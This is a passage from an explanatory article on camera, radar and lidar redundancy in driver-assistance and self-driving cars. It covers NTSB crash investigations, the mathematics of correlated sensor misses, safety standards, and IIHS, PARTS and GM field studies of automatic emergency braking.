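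The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar. Because the camera had not confirmed the detection, confidence in it stayed at 0 and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to respond. Investigators could not establish whether the car gave the warning.

Letting either sensor trigger braking would hardly have helped at that point. With 15 m left and immediate braking at 8 m/s², the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at about 100 km/h. Braking on the radar signal would have made a real difference only if the radar had detected the Elantra earlier. The record does not show whether it did, because it covers only two seconds and only the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead. An earlier radar echo that the software discarded would not appear in it.

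The car's monitoring system recorded the driver as looking forwards, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows what is probably a phone held above the steering wheel. The system did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in the same direction. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was also driving 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. In April 2026 she was awaiting trial on a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, according to Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026).

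The NTSB named the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause. It listed her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run far above the speed limit as contributing factors. It concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

#### Ford's explanation

Ford told the NTSB that the crashes were beyond what its system could do, according to investigation documents quoted by TechCrunch (2026). The company cited high speed, nearby vehicles' manoeuvres and environmental conditions, and said it would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect and classify a target "with enough confidence for the AEB system to respond". It attributed this to the limits of "the industry's sensing technologies".

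The owner's manual was less clear. According to the manual, AEB could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it might perform worse at night. The manual left out the fact that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed.

Ford had an interest in presenting the failure as an industry-wide limit, and the NTSB did not test whether other cars would have done better. The NTSB agreed, however, that the crashes were probably beyond the Fords' capabilities. The cars had done well in ratings tests, but in those tests they approached stopped vehicles at no more than 80 km/h.

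Besides these two crashes, NHTSA identified four more frontal collisions in which Fords hit stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects in their lane. It also found a pattern of complaints that cruise control had not slowed for vehicles ahead. Shepardson reported that the agency had three BlueCruise investigations open at the end of March 2026. He also reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

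Even late braking could save lives at these speeds. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 44 m away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in rear-end collisions is about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

In Philadelphia, the radar probably registered the Elantra, but under Ford's rule its signal was not enough for AEB to act. The camera software detected no threat, so a single-camera car with the same software would not have braked either. The crashes do not show that radar is useless or that one camera would have done as well.

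### The Uber crash and changing labels

In an earlier crash, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with even more sensors (cameras, radar and lidar) killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself under the supervision of a safety operator. Uber was developing a driverless taxi, but its software, like that of a driver-assistance system, had to combine signals from several sensors to track one moving object.

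The NTSB's 2019 report found that the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 70 km/h. She was more than 100 m away, about three times the distance the vehicle needed to stop. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other" when the lidar detected her. The label switched between the two several times and later became "bicycle". The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

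Each change of label also erased the position history the software used to predict her path. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 m sideways in two seconds, which is enough to show that she will enter the lane. Without her earlier positions, the software could not use that movement, and it often treated her as stationary or assumed she was travelling along the next lane.

The software detected the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving.

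The vehicle had detected her in time, so more sensors could not have fixed this. Software can avoid the problem by tracking an object's position separately from its label. If the camera and lidar disagree about whether something is a bicycle, the car can still calculate that it is moving into the lane.

### Does disagreement make a system worse?

Elon Musk argues that ambiguity between sensors increases risk. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote on X in August 2025. He said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

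The argument holds for badly designed fusion. In the weighted average above, the radar got 99.7 percent of the weight because the software assumed a radar error of 0.5 m. If wrong matches make the actual error larger than about 9 m, the combined estimate is worse than the camera's alone. Adding a radar and requiring both sensors to agree before the car acts can do similar harm, because the car will miss hazards for which it would have braked with the camera alone.

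Andrej Karpathy presented several of Tesla's practical examples in a talk in June 2021. In one, the radar repeatedly lost and re-detected a car that was braking hard, so the combined estimate of that car's speed fluctuated sharply. In another, the radar's echo from a bridge made the car slow down unnecessarily. Tesla's new camera-only software handled both situations better than the older software with radar. However, Tesla had greatly improved the camera software in the meantime, and its radar could not measure height. The examples are good evidence against that radar in that system, but weaker evidence against imaging radar, which can distinguish a bridge from a stopped car.

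When the sensors disagree, the software should normally use the radar for distance and closing speed, and the camera for direction and type of object. It can give an unreliable sensor less weight or ignore it. In theory, then, adding a sensor doesn't make the system worse on average if the software has accurate estimates of each sensor's reliability. Tesla's argument holds only if engineers can't estimate that reliability well enough, or if their time is better spent on the cameras. Karpathy made the point about time, which is more convincing than the claim that disagreement is harmful in itself.

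Removing the radar avoids conflicts between radar and camera, but it also removes a way to detect camera errors. If glare hides a van, a camera-only car has no sign that anything is wrong, while a car with radar can use the disagreement to warn the driver or increase its following distance. Tesla's camera-only cars still have to resolve disagreements, because their cameras have overlapping views and an object's label can change from one frame to the next.

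Complaints of phantom braking in Tesla's cars do not clearly support Musk's view either. They rose after the company removed radar, though news coverage also contributed to the increase.

### When a fused network loses a sensor

A network trained only on signals from two sensors together may do badly when one is missing, because it has learned to depend on both. *UniBEV* (2024) tested this on the nuScenes dataset, using cameras and lidar together, lidar alone, and cameras alone. Averaged over the three conditions, the UniBEV network, which was designed to cope with a missing sensor, scored 52.5 mean average precision (mAP), compared with 43.5 for the widely used network BEVFusion.

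Developers can prepare a network for sensor failures by blanking out one sensor at random during training or by changing the network's structure. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, built a network with three detection stages, one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. For each possible object, the network selects the stage that suits the quality of the signals. They tested it with missing or blocked cameras, a missing lidar, and a lidar with fewer beams or a narrower view. It did better than earlier networks, which they found had tied the two sensors too closely together.

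Paek and Kong (2025) added imaging radar in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*. Their network converts camera, lidar and radar features into a common form, then weights each sensor separately for each patch of the scene. If snow covers part of the camera's view, the network can rely on the other sensors there and still use the rest of the image. On the K-Radar recordings, it detected objects more accurately than earlier sensor-fusion networks, including when sensors were degraded or missing.

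Some fused networks adapt less well. The camera and lidar network in the earlier K-Radar comparison did far worse in fog than radar alone, probably in part because fog degrades both cameras and lidar.

A degraded sensor can be more dangerous than a missing one because it keeps sending plausible data. A misaligned radar, for example, still measures distance almost correctly but places every vehicle too far to one side. Software can detect this by comparing the radar's directions with the camera's for many vehicles, because random errors cancel out over time while the error from misalignment is always in the same direction. Researchers have also shown that attacks on one or more sensors can mislead systems that combine them.

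These studies mostly remove a lidar or cameras from research networks with several sensors. Their results apply less well to an ordinary car with one camera and one radar, which loses the lane lines and most of the information about what each object is when it loses the camera. The car can still use radar to warn of a slower vehicle ahead, but it cannot keep steering, so the software has to hand that task back to the driver.

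## How much reliability a second sensor can buy

A second sensor improves reliability when it detects a hazard that the first one misses. How often this happens depends on each sensor's miss rate and on whether both tend to miss the same hazards. Engineers know much less about this overlap than about the separate miss rates, and the overlap often has the larger effect.

### From independent to correlated misses

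Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one hazard in 100, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, the radar also misses one in 100 of the hazards that the camera misses. The car then fails to detect one hazard in 10,000, a hundredth as many as with the camera alone.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both sensors always miss the same hazards. For two sensors with the same miss rate *p*,

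$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

With a miss rate of 1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both miss, per 10,000 hazards | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 times |
| 0.25 | 26 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 100 | None |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two sensors' misses makes joint misses eleven times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. However good the sensors are, the improvement from adding the second one cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.1 the limit is tenfold.

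Misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose 5 percent of hazards appear in heavy rain, where each sensor misses one in ten, and each misses about one in 190 in other conditions. Overall, each sensor misses one hazard in 100. But both miss the same hazard 5.3 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if their misses were independent, and 95 percent of these joint misses happen in heavy rain.

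The camera and radar can also miss the same hazard less often than they would if their failures were independent, for example if the camera misses hazards mainly in fog and the radar mainly beside guard rails.

A sensor can have a low average miss rate and still usually miss the hazard that matters most. Many radar systems discard the echo of a van that was already standing still when it came into view. Such a radar misses nearly all of these vans, so adding it hardly helps detect them, even if it detects nearly all moving traffic.

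### Mobileye's case for nearly independent errors

Amnon Shashua persuaded carmakers to accept a single camera for driver assistance, but he has argued for more sensors in driverless cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for no more than one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take over a billion hours, about as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. Instead, they proposed three subsystems, each using a different technology, that would decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

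The majority misses a hazard only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs. If each subsystem has a miss rate of at most *p*, and each pair misses together at most *c* times as often as independent subsystems would, then

$$P(\text{majority misses}) \le 3\,c\,p^2$$

The same limit applies to false alarms, so the chance of either error is at most 6*cp*². With a third subsystem, a single braking rule can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas with only two, a designer has to choose which to reduce.

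If *c* is 1, the majority will meet the target even if each subsystem makes one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore concluded that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, because developers could test each subsystem separately.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on *c* staying small. In terms of correlation,

$$c = 1 + \rho\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

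A correlation of 0.1 makes *c* about 11 for sensors that miss one hazard in 100, but about 10,000 for sensors that miss one in 100,000. In the second case, the limit on the combined error is six in a million, thousands of times higher than the target. Keeping *c* at 11 with these better sensors would require a correlation of about 0.0001, so the assumption becomes stricter as the sensors improve.

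The researchers based the assumption on physics, not on measured errors. Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. These differences are a good reason to combine the two sensors.

Their argument for a camera and a lidar is weaker. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts from reflections off particles in the air. Since the vote counts misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide. But fog also shortens a lidar's range, from 200 m to about 48 m in the earlier example, so both sensors can miss the same van.

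### Multiplying hours by hours

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) applies the idea to two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye. He calculated that if each subsystem fails dangerously once per 10,000 hours, both fail together once per 100 million hours. He called this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving.

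Even if the failures are independent, the calculation has a more serious flaw. Weast multiplied 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours, which gives square hours. The multiplication rule for independent events applies to probabilities, and a failure has a probability only over a stated period. In any one hour, each subsystem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so both fail within the same hour once per 100 million hours. The answer should not depend on the period chosen, but the same method gives one joint failure per 4.2 million hours with periods of one day, and one per 360 billion hours with periods of one second.

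The missing quantity is how long each failure lasts. Suppose the subsystems fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and their failures last τ₁ and τ₂ on average. The first subsystem is out of action for a fraction λ₁τ₁ of the time. Meanwhile the second keeps failing at its usual rate, which produces joint failures at a rate of λ₁λ₂τ₁. Adding those in which the second subsystem fails first gives

$$\lambda_{\text{joint}} = \lambda_1 \lambda_2\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2)$$

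The formula holds when each subsystem works nearly all the time. For two subsystems that each fail once per 10,000 hours, it gives these results.

| Length of each failure | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 billion hours |
| 1 minute | 3 billion hours |
| 1 hour | 50 million hours |
| 24 hours | 2.1 million hours |

Weast's figure is correct only if the two durations add up to one hour. It is far too pessimistic for a camera that misses a vehicle for a second, and too optimistic for faults that persist.

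For example, a minor bump might leave a radar misaligned for 100 hours of driving before anyone notices. If the camera's failures last only a second, both subsystems will be out of action at the same time about once per million hours. A program that detected the misalignment within an hour would reduce this to about once per 100 million hours. Finding faults quickly can therefore help as much as making them rarer.

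A second subsystem does not help against a cause that disables both subsystems at once. If one failure in 100 has such a cause, these failures alone disable both subsystems once per million hours, however short they are.

### When a miss leads to a collision

A missed object does no harm if the car was not going to hit it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) therefore multiplies the rate of dangerous misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision. MTBF stands for mean time between failures.

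The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, used 150 hours of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if it was slower and less than five seconds away. Vehicles were in such situations about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, a driverless car that made one severe miss per 20,000 hours could have one severe collision per 100,000 hours. Human drivers on German motorways have one per 130,000 hours.

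To illustrate their method, Oboril and colleagues also tested a research lidar network on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The researchers counted each frame as a separate error and calculated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives one every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model does not account for how long an error lasts. At five frames a second, the misses averaged just over a second. Three misses are too few to show what is typical, and a production system should perform much better.

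The model also treats misses and dangerous situations as independent. That assumption is doubtful for an obstacle such as an overturned truck, which is dangerous because it blocks the lane and hard to recognise because few training images show one.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures how often neural networks make errors on the same images. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to identify handwritten letters or objects in small colour photographs. The two networks in a pair learned from either the same images or separate sets. The researchers also varied the networks' structure and the method of setting their initial values, and repeated each experiment ten times.

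| Task | Correlation with the same training images | Correlation with separate training images |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Photographs | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |

Using separate training images reduced the correlation between the networks' errors somewhat, while using a different structure or starting method made almost no difference. With separate training images, each network misidentified about 10 percent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1 percent. A correlation of 0.58 raises this to about 6 percent.

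When the researchers sorted the images by how certain the two networks were, the correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 in the most certain group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. If one network was wrong about an image in the most certain group, the other almost always was too.

They then penalised the networks during training for making the same errors. A strong penalty reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent. A moderate penalty worked best, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and improving the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

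Giving each network a different view helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Even so, all five networks were wrong on about 3 percent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent.

If road sensors behaved the same way, a second program analysing the same camera image would leave more than half of the misses, and a sensor with a different view would leave about a quarter. But Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar. Identifying a digit is far simpler than finding a pedestrian at night, and the five views all came from the same three-dimensional data. A radar's errors should overlap less with a camera's, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

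### What makes different sensors fail together

Even sensors that work on different principles share a car, a road and usually some software.

| Common cause | How it can defeat both sensors | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | A downpour blurs the camera's image and weakens the radar's echoes | Lower speed and an early warning to the driver |
| Training data | Neither sensor's network has learned from examples of overturned trucks | More varied recordings |
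| Software | One tracking program discards an object that both sensors detected | A separate, simpler program that can also trigger braking |
| Timing | A clock error puts the two detections in different places | Checks on when each measurement was made |
| Calibration | A misaligned sensor prevents the software from matching correct detections | Continuous comparison of the sensors' directions |
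| Power | A drop in voltage shuts down both sensors or their shared computer | Separate power supplies |

Shared training data can lead two sensors to make the same error even when each has its own network. Suppose developers label radar recordings from camera images taken at the same time. If fog hides a van from the camera, nobody labels it, and the radar network learns to treat the van's echo as background. The network then repeats the camera's error, although the radar received a usable signal.

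In the Uber crash in Tempe, the common cause was software: one program kept erasing the pedestrian's position history, whichever sensors had detected her.

Possenti and colleagues conclude that redundancy works reasonably well when a single condition affects one type of sensor, such as sunlight blinding a camera. They consider it less reliable against software and calibration faults, because the data can look normal. For example, a frozen camera may keep sending its last good image. The longest camera delay in their simulations was 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 27 m.

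Faults can also combine. A small crack in a lens may do little harm in dry weather but let in moisture that condenses and scatters light. Because the distortion changes with the conditions, a program that looks for one fault at a time may not recognise it. The researchers worked out such combinations from known individual faults, so their work does not show how often the combinations occur on the road.

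### What the safety standards cover

Two international standards divide these problems by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed amplifier or a software crash in a radar. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera that cannot detect a van in fog. A cracked lens that lets in moisture does not fit neatly into either category.

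Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver can prevent the harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be, from ordinary quality management up to ASIL D, the strictest level. For the most serious hazards, a manufacturer may need a backup component or a way to detect a fault and switch the function off safely.

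The standard takes the intended function as given and does not cover whether that function is safe enough. For example, if the specification does not require the car to slow down for potholes, failing to do so is not a malfunction. This example comes from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind a BMW system that lets drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic jams.

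Under ISO 26262, engineers are also expected to correct every error they find, which doesn't suit object recognition. If the specification requires the car to detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m, thorough testing will always reveal exceptions. Under ISO 21448, developers instead look for the situations that cause such errors, improve the system and keep monitoring it after sale. For cars that let the driver look away, they also need an acceptable rate of harm and a way to translate it into requirements for each sensor. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on how to do this.

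A duplicate camera can be enough to cover a hardware fault, which falls under ISO 26262. But a performance limit such as poor detection in fog, which falls under ISO 21448, calls for a different kind of sensor.

### The driver as a backup

Driver-assistance systems can have less redundancy because the driver can correct many of their errors. But in an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system that steers violently is dangerous even if the driver holds the wheel firmly. The manufacturer must therefore meet the strictest requirements, but a simple limit on steering force is enough to meet them, without a second camera or radar.

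The driver can usually correct a gentler drift out of the lane. The researchers suggest a limit of one such failure per 1,000 hours, purely as an illustration. Weast's target for a driverless car was one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

These lower requirements are reasonable only if the driver pays attention. Suppose cruise control fails to respond to a slower vehicle once per 1,000 hours, and the driver always brakes in time when looking at the road. If the driver looks away 60 times an hour for two seconds at a time, one failure in 30 goes uncorrected, or one per 30,000 hours. If the driver trusts the system enough to look away half the time, one failure goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours. That fifteenfold increase is larger than the ninefold reduction in failures from adding a second sensor at a correlation of 0.1.

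A driver's errors are also correlated with the camera's, because fog and low sun make it harder for both to see. Radar is largely unaffected by these conditions. Both drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes were distracted, even though they were legally responsible for driving, so a driver isn't always a reliable backup.

The argument is weaker still for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is most useful when the driver, who is the backup, has already failed to react. If AEB also misses the hazard, a pedestrian in front of the car has no protection left. A second sensor can therefore be worth more for AEB than for cruise control with an attentive driver. Regulators can still reasonably treat a miss as less serious than a violent steering error, because a miss adds no new danger.

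### How much driving it takes to show that failures are rare

A test without failures does not prove that failures are as rare as the manufacturer says. If a system fails once per 10,000 hours on average, it still has a 37 percent chance of completing a 10,000-hour test without failing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the number of failure-free trials or hours must be at least

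$$N = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim | Test without failures |
|---|---|
| One miss in 100 hazards | 300 hazards |
| One joint miss in 10,000 hazards | 30,000 hazards |
| One failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| One joint failure per 50 million hours | 150 million hours |

At an average of 60 km/h, 150 million hours of driving covers 9 billion km. Even 30,000 hazards are hard to collect in traffic. At the Cadillacs' rate of about one braking event per 10,000 miles, 30,000 events would take 300 million miles, and most of those events would not be emergencies.

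Testing the sensors separately takes much less driving. In another BMW example, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Demonstrating this rate on the complete system would take about 100 times as many encounters. But if the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the car would fail roughly 25 to 50 times as often. The example is deliberately simple, and BMW's full method includes an analysis of dependence between sensors.

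Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images are needed to test whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. On their most favourable assumptions, a direct test requires 1.5 trillion. Testing two independent subsystems separately requires 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises that to 37 billion.

A manufacturer would also have to prove that the correlation is low, which takes about as much data as testing the complete system. If two sensors each miss one hazard in 100, the researchers' method requires data on about 38,000 hazards to show with 95 percent confidence that the correlation is below 0.01.

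Cars already on the road could supply the driving hours needed to measure the failure rate. If each is driven 300 hours a year, a million cars cover 150 million hours in six months. However, a major software update can change the rate, so earlier results may no longer apply.

Joint misses are also hard to find in the records. When a radar detects a van and the camera does not, software can save the disagreement for engineers to examine. If both miss the van, there is no disagreement to save, and engineers may learn of the miss only because the driver braked hard or the car crashed.

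## What track tests and crash records show

The most direct public comparison of sensor types involves only eight cars, all small SUVs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, drove each one towards a pedestrian dummy on a covered track in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports the results.

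### Eight small SUVs in the dark

| Car | Sensors | Result in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota C-HR | Camera and radar | One of the two best, and the best with low beams |
| Ford Bronco Sport | Camera and radar | One of the two best |
| Hyundai Venue | Camera and radar | Similar to the cars without radar |
| Honda CR-V | Camera and radar | Similar to the cars without radar, but one of the two worst with low beams |
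| Volvo XC40 | Camera and radar | Similar to the cars without radar, but one of the two worst with low beams |
| Subaru Forester | Stereo cameras | Similar to the Venue, CR-V and XC40 |
| Chevrolet Trailblazer | One camera | Similar to the Venue, CR-V and XC40 |
| Volkswagen Taos | Radar only | About the same as in daylight, when it was the worst of the eight |

The two best cars both had radar, but this is weak evidence that radar helped, because five of the seven cars with a camera also had radar. If radar made no difference, the top two of those seven would both have radar 48 percent of the time.

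The Taos's results confirm that radar does not need light, but they also show that a sensor unaffected by darkness can still be poor at detecting pedestrians, who reflect radio waves weakly.

On IIHS's daytime rating scale, the cars with cameras typically dropped from "superior" in daylight to "advanced" in the dark with high beams, and to "basic" with low beams. Better headlights didn't clearly help. Even when IIHS fitted the C-HR with poor headlights, it beat every other car on low beams, including the CR-V and XC40, whose headlights IIHS rates as good. Something else about the C-HR must have made the difference, such as its camera, its software or the way it used its radar, but the test cannot show which.

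IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) cites the C-HR's large speed reductions as proof that carmakers can build systems that work at night. One car's good results reasonably support that conclusion, but ranking the sensors would require results from many more cars.

### Later ratings

IIHS published its first official night ratings of pedestrian autobrake in August 2022. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), only four of 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups earned the top grade: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. More than half earned the lowest grade or no credit, and those with no credit hit the pedestrian dummy in every run.

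Carrier Management (2022) lists six more cars that earned the middle grade, "advanced". One was the Subaru Ascent, whose EyeSight system measures distance with stereo cameras. The Ascent therefore did better than 13 of the 23 vehicles. Many of those 13 probably had radar, since NHTSA estimates that only about 5 percent of new cars rely on a single camera.

IIHS does not sort these ratings by sensor, and differences in headlights would make that harder. According to AutoInformed's *Night Testing Scores of Pedestrian Automatic Braking Poor*, the rating of a system with a camera applies only to cars with the same headlights as the test car. Two versions of one model with identical sensors but different headlights can therefore perform differently.

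Stereo cameras also did well in a harder test that IIHS introduced in 2024, which used higher speeds and included a motorcycle and a large truck among the targets. IIHS (2024) reported that the Subaru Forester was the only one of the first ten small SUVs tested to earn a "good" rating. The Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4 were rated "acceptable", and the Ford Escape, Hyundai Tucson and Jeep Compass were rated "marginal". A car with a well-developed stereo system can evidently match or beat cars with radar on a track. The Forester's result is weak evidence of how single-camera cars would perform, because a single camera has to infer the distance that a stereo pair measures.

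### Pedestrian crashes by day and by night

IIHS also examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. Jessica Cicchino, its vice president of research, compared the crash rates of identical models with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). She adjusted for headlight quality and for the driver's age and sex. Cars with AEB had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 percent fewer that caused injury.

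For nearly 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, without artificial light | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
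| Car turning | No reduction |

The result for unlit roads matters because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on them at night. But dividing the study's 650 crashes into groups leaves few in each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Unlit roads also tend to have higher speed limits, which makes it hard to separate the effect of darkness from that of speed.

Cicchino's published results don't separate cars with radar from cars without it. Many of the cars probably had radar, and if so, adding it was not enough to solve the problem of dark roads at the time. IIHS noted that the systems that did best on its dark track were too new to be in the study.

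### How PARTS counts crashes that did not happen

A much larger study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data and which the non-profit company MITRE runs. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these lists with police reports from 16 US states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed between 2016 and 2023.

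Police reports do not record how far each car had driven, so PARTS estimated a car's exposure to traffic from the number of times another vehicle had run into the back of it. AEB should have little effect on those crashes, but it should reduce crashes in which the car runs into the vehicle ahead.

| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| The car ran into the vehicle ahead | 115,248 | 467,649 |
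| Another vehicle ran into the car from behind | 364,432 | 618,350 |
| First row divided by second | 0.316 | 0.756 |

The effect of AEB is

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{0.316}{0.756} = 58\%$$

This raw figure is too high because cars with AEB also differ from cars without it in age, model and driver. PARTS adjusted for such differences and estimated 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50.

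For pedestrian AEB, the adjustment made a much larger difference. In the raw counts, which include 4,168 pedestrian crashes of cars with the function and 12,883 of cars without it, the reduction was 26 percent. After adjustment, it was 9 percent, with an interval of 3 to 14 percent. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit came from other differences between the two groups. An unadjusted comparison of cars with and without radar could be just as misleading.

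PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used the same data to estimate the effect on injuries. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55 percent, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42 percent. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems were not designed to handle. AEB was also less effective at reducing crashes in darkness and bad weather.

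PARTS has the largest set of crash records on driver assistance, but those records cannot yet show what radar adds. PARTS states that its data do not distinguish AEB with a camera alone from AEB with a camera and radar. Its rules also require at least three manufacturers in each vehicle segment, so that nobody can identify one company's results.

PARTS found that models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also prevented fewer crashes in traffic. This is some evidence that track results reflect performance on the road, although many models had no usable test results.

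### General Motors cars with and without radar

Researchers at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and General Motors did group vehicles by sensor type. In *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) matched 10.9 million GM vehicles with police reports from 14 states, using the same method as PARTS. They separated vehicles whose AEB used radar, with or without a camera, from those whose AEB used a camera without radar.

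In *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer cars. Both studies measured the reduction in rear-end crashes relative to cars without forward collision warning or automatic forward braking.

| | With radar | Camera without radar |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes in the sample, 2013–2020 models | 2,074 | 4,981 |
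| Reduction, 2013–2020 models | 45% | 40% |
| Reduction in injury crashes, 2013–2020 models | 58% | 55% |
| Reduction, 2017–2021 models | 49% | 40% |
| Reduction in injury crashes, 2017–2021 models | 57% | 53% |

Suppose cars without any of these functions have 100 rear-end crashes. Based on the earlier study, similar cars with camera AEB would have 60 and those with radar AEB would have 55, which is 8 percent fewer. Based on the later study, the camera cars would have 60 and the radar cars 51, which is 15 percent fewer. The radar cars would also have 7 to 9 percent fewer injury crashes than the camera cars.

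These gains are worthwhile, but they are far below the hundredfold improvement that two sensors with independent misses could give in theory. Many of the remaining crashes probably had nothing to do with detection, for example because the road was slippery or the driver had switched AEB off, and a second sensor cannot prevent those. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that the camera and radar nearly always miss the same vehicles.

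Several things besides radar could explain the gap. GM's camera AEB worked only below 50 mph (80 km/h). Leslie and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on the speed limit, perhaps because most rear-end crashes happen on slower roads. Vehicle type did seem to matter. Camera AEB reduced crashes by about 47 percent in sedans, close to the figure for radar, but reduced them less in larger vehicles, a difference they could not explain.

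The difference is also uncertain. In the unadjusted counts for the 2013–2020 models, the radar cars had 5 percent fewer rear-end crashes than the camera cars, with a rough 95 percent interval from 11 percent fewer to 1 percent more. GM paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, but it sells both kinds of system, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

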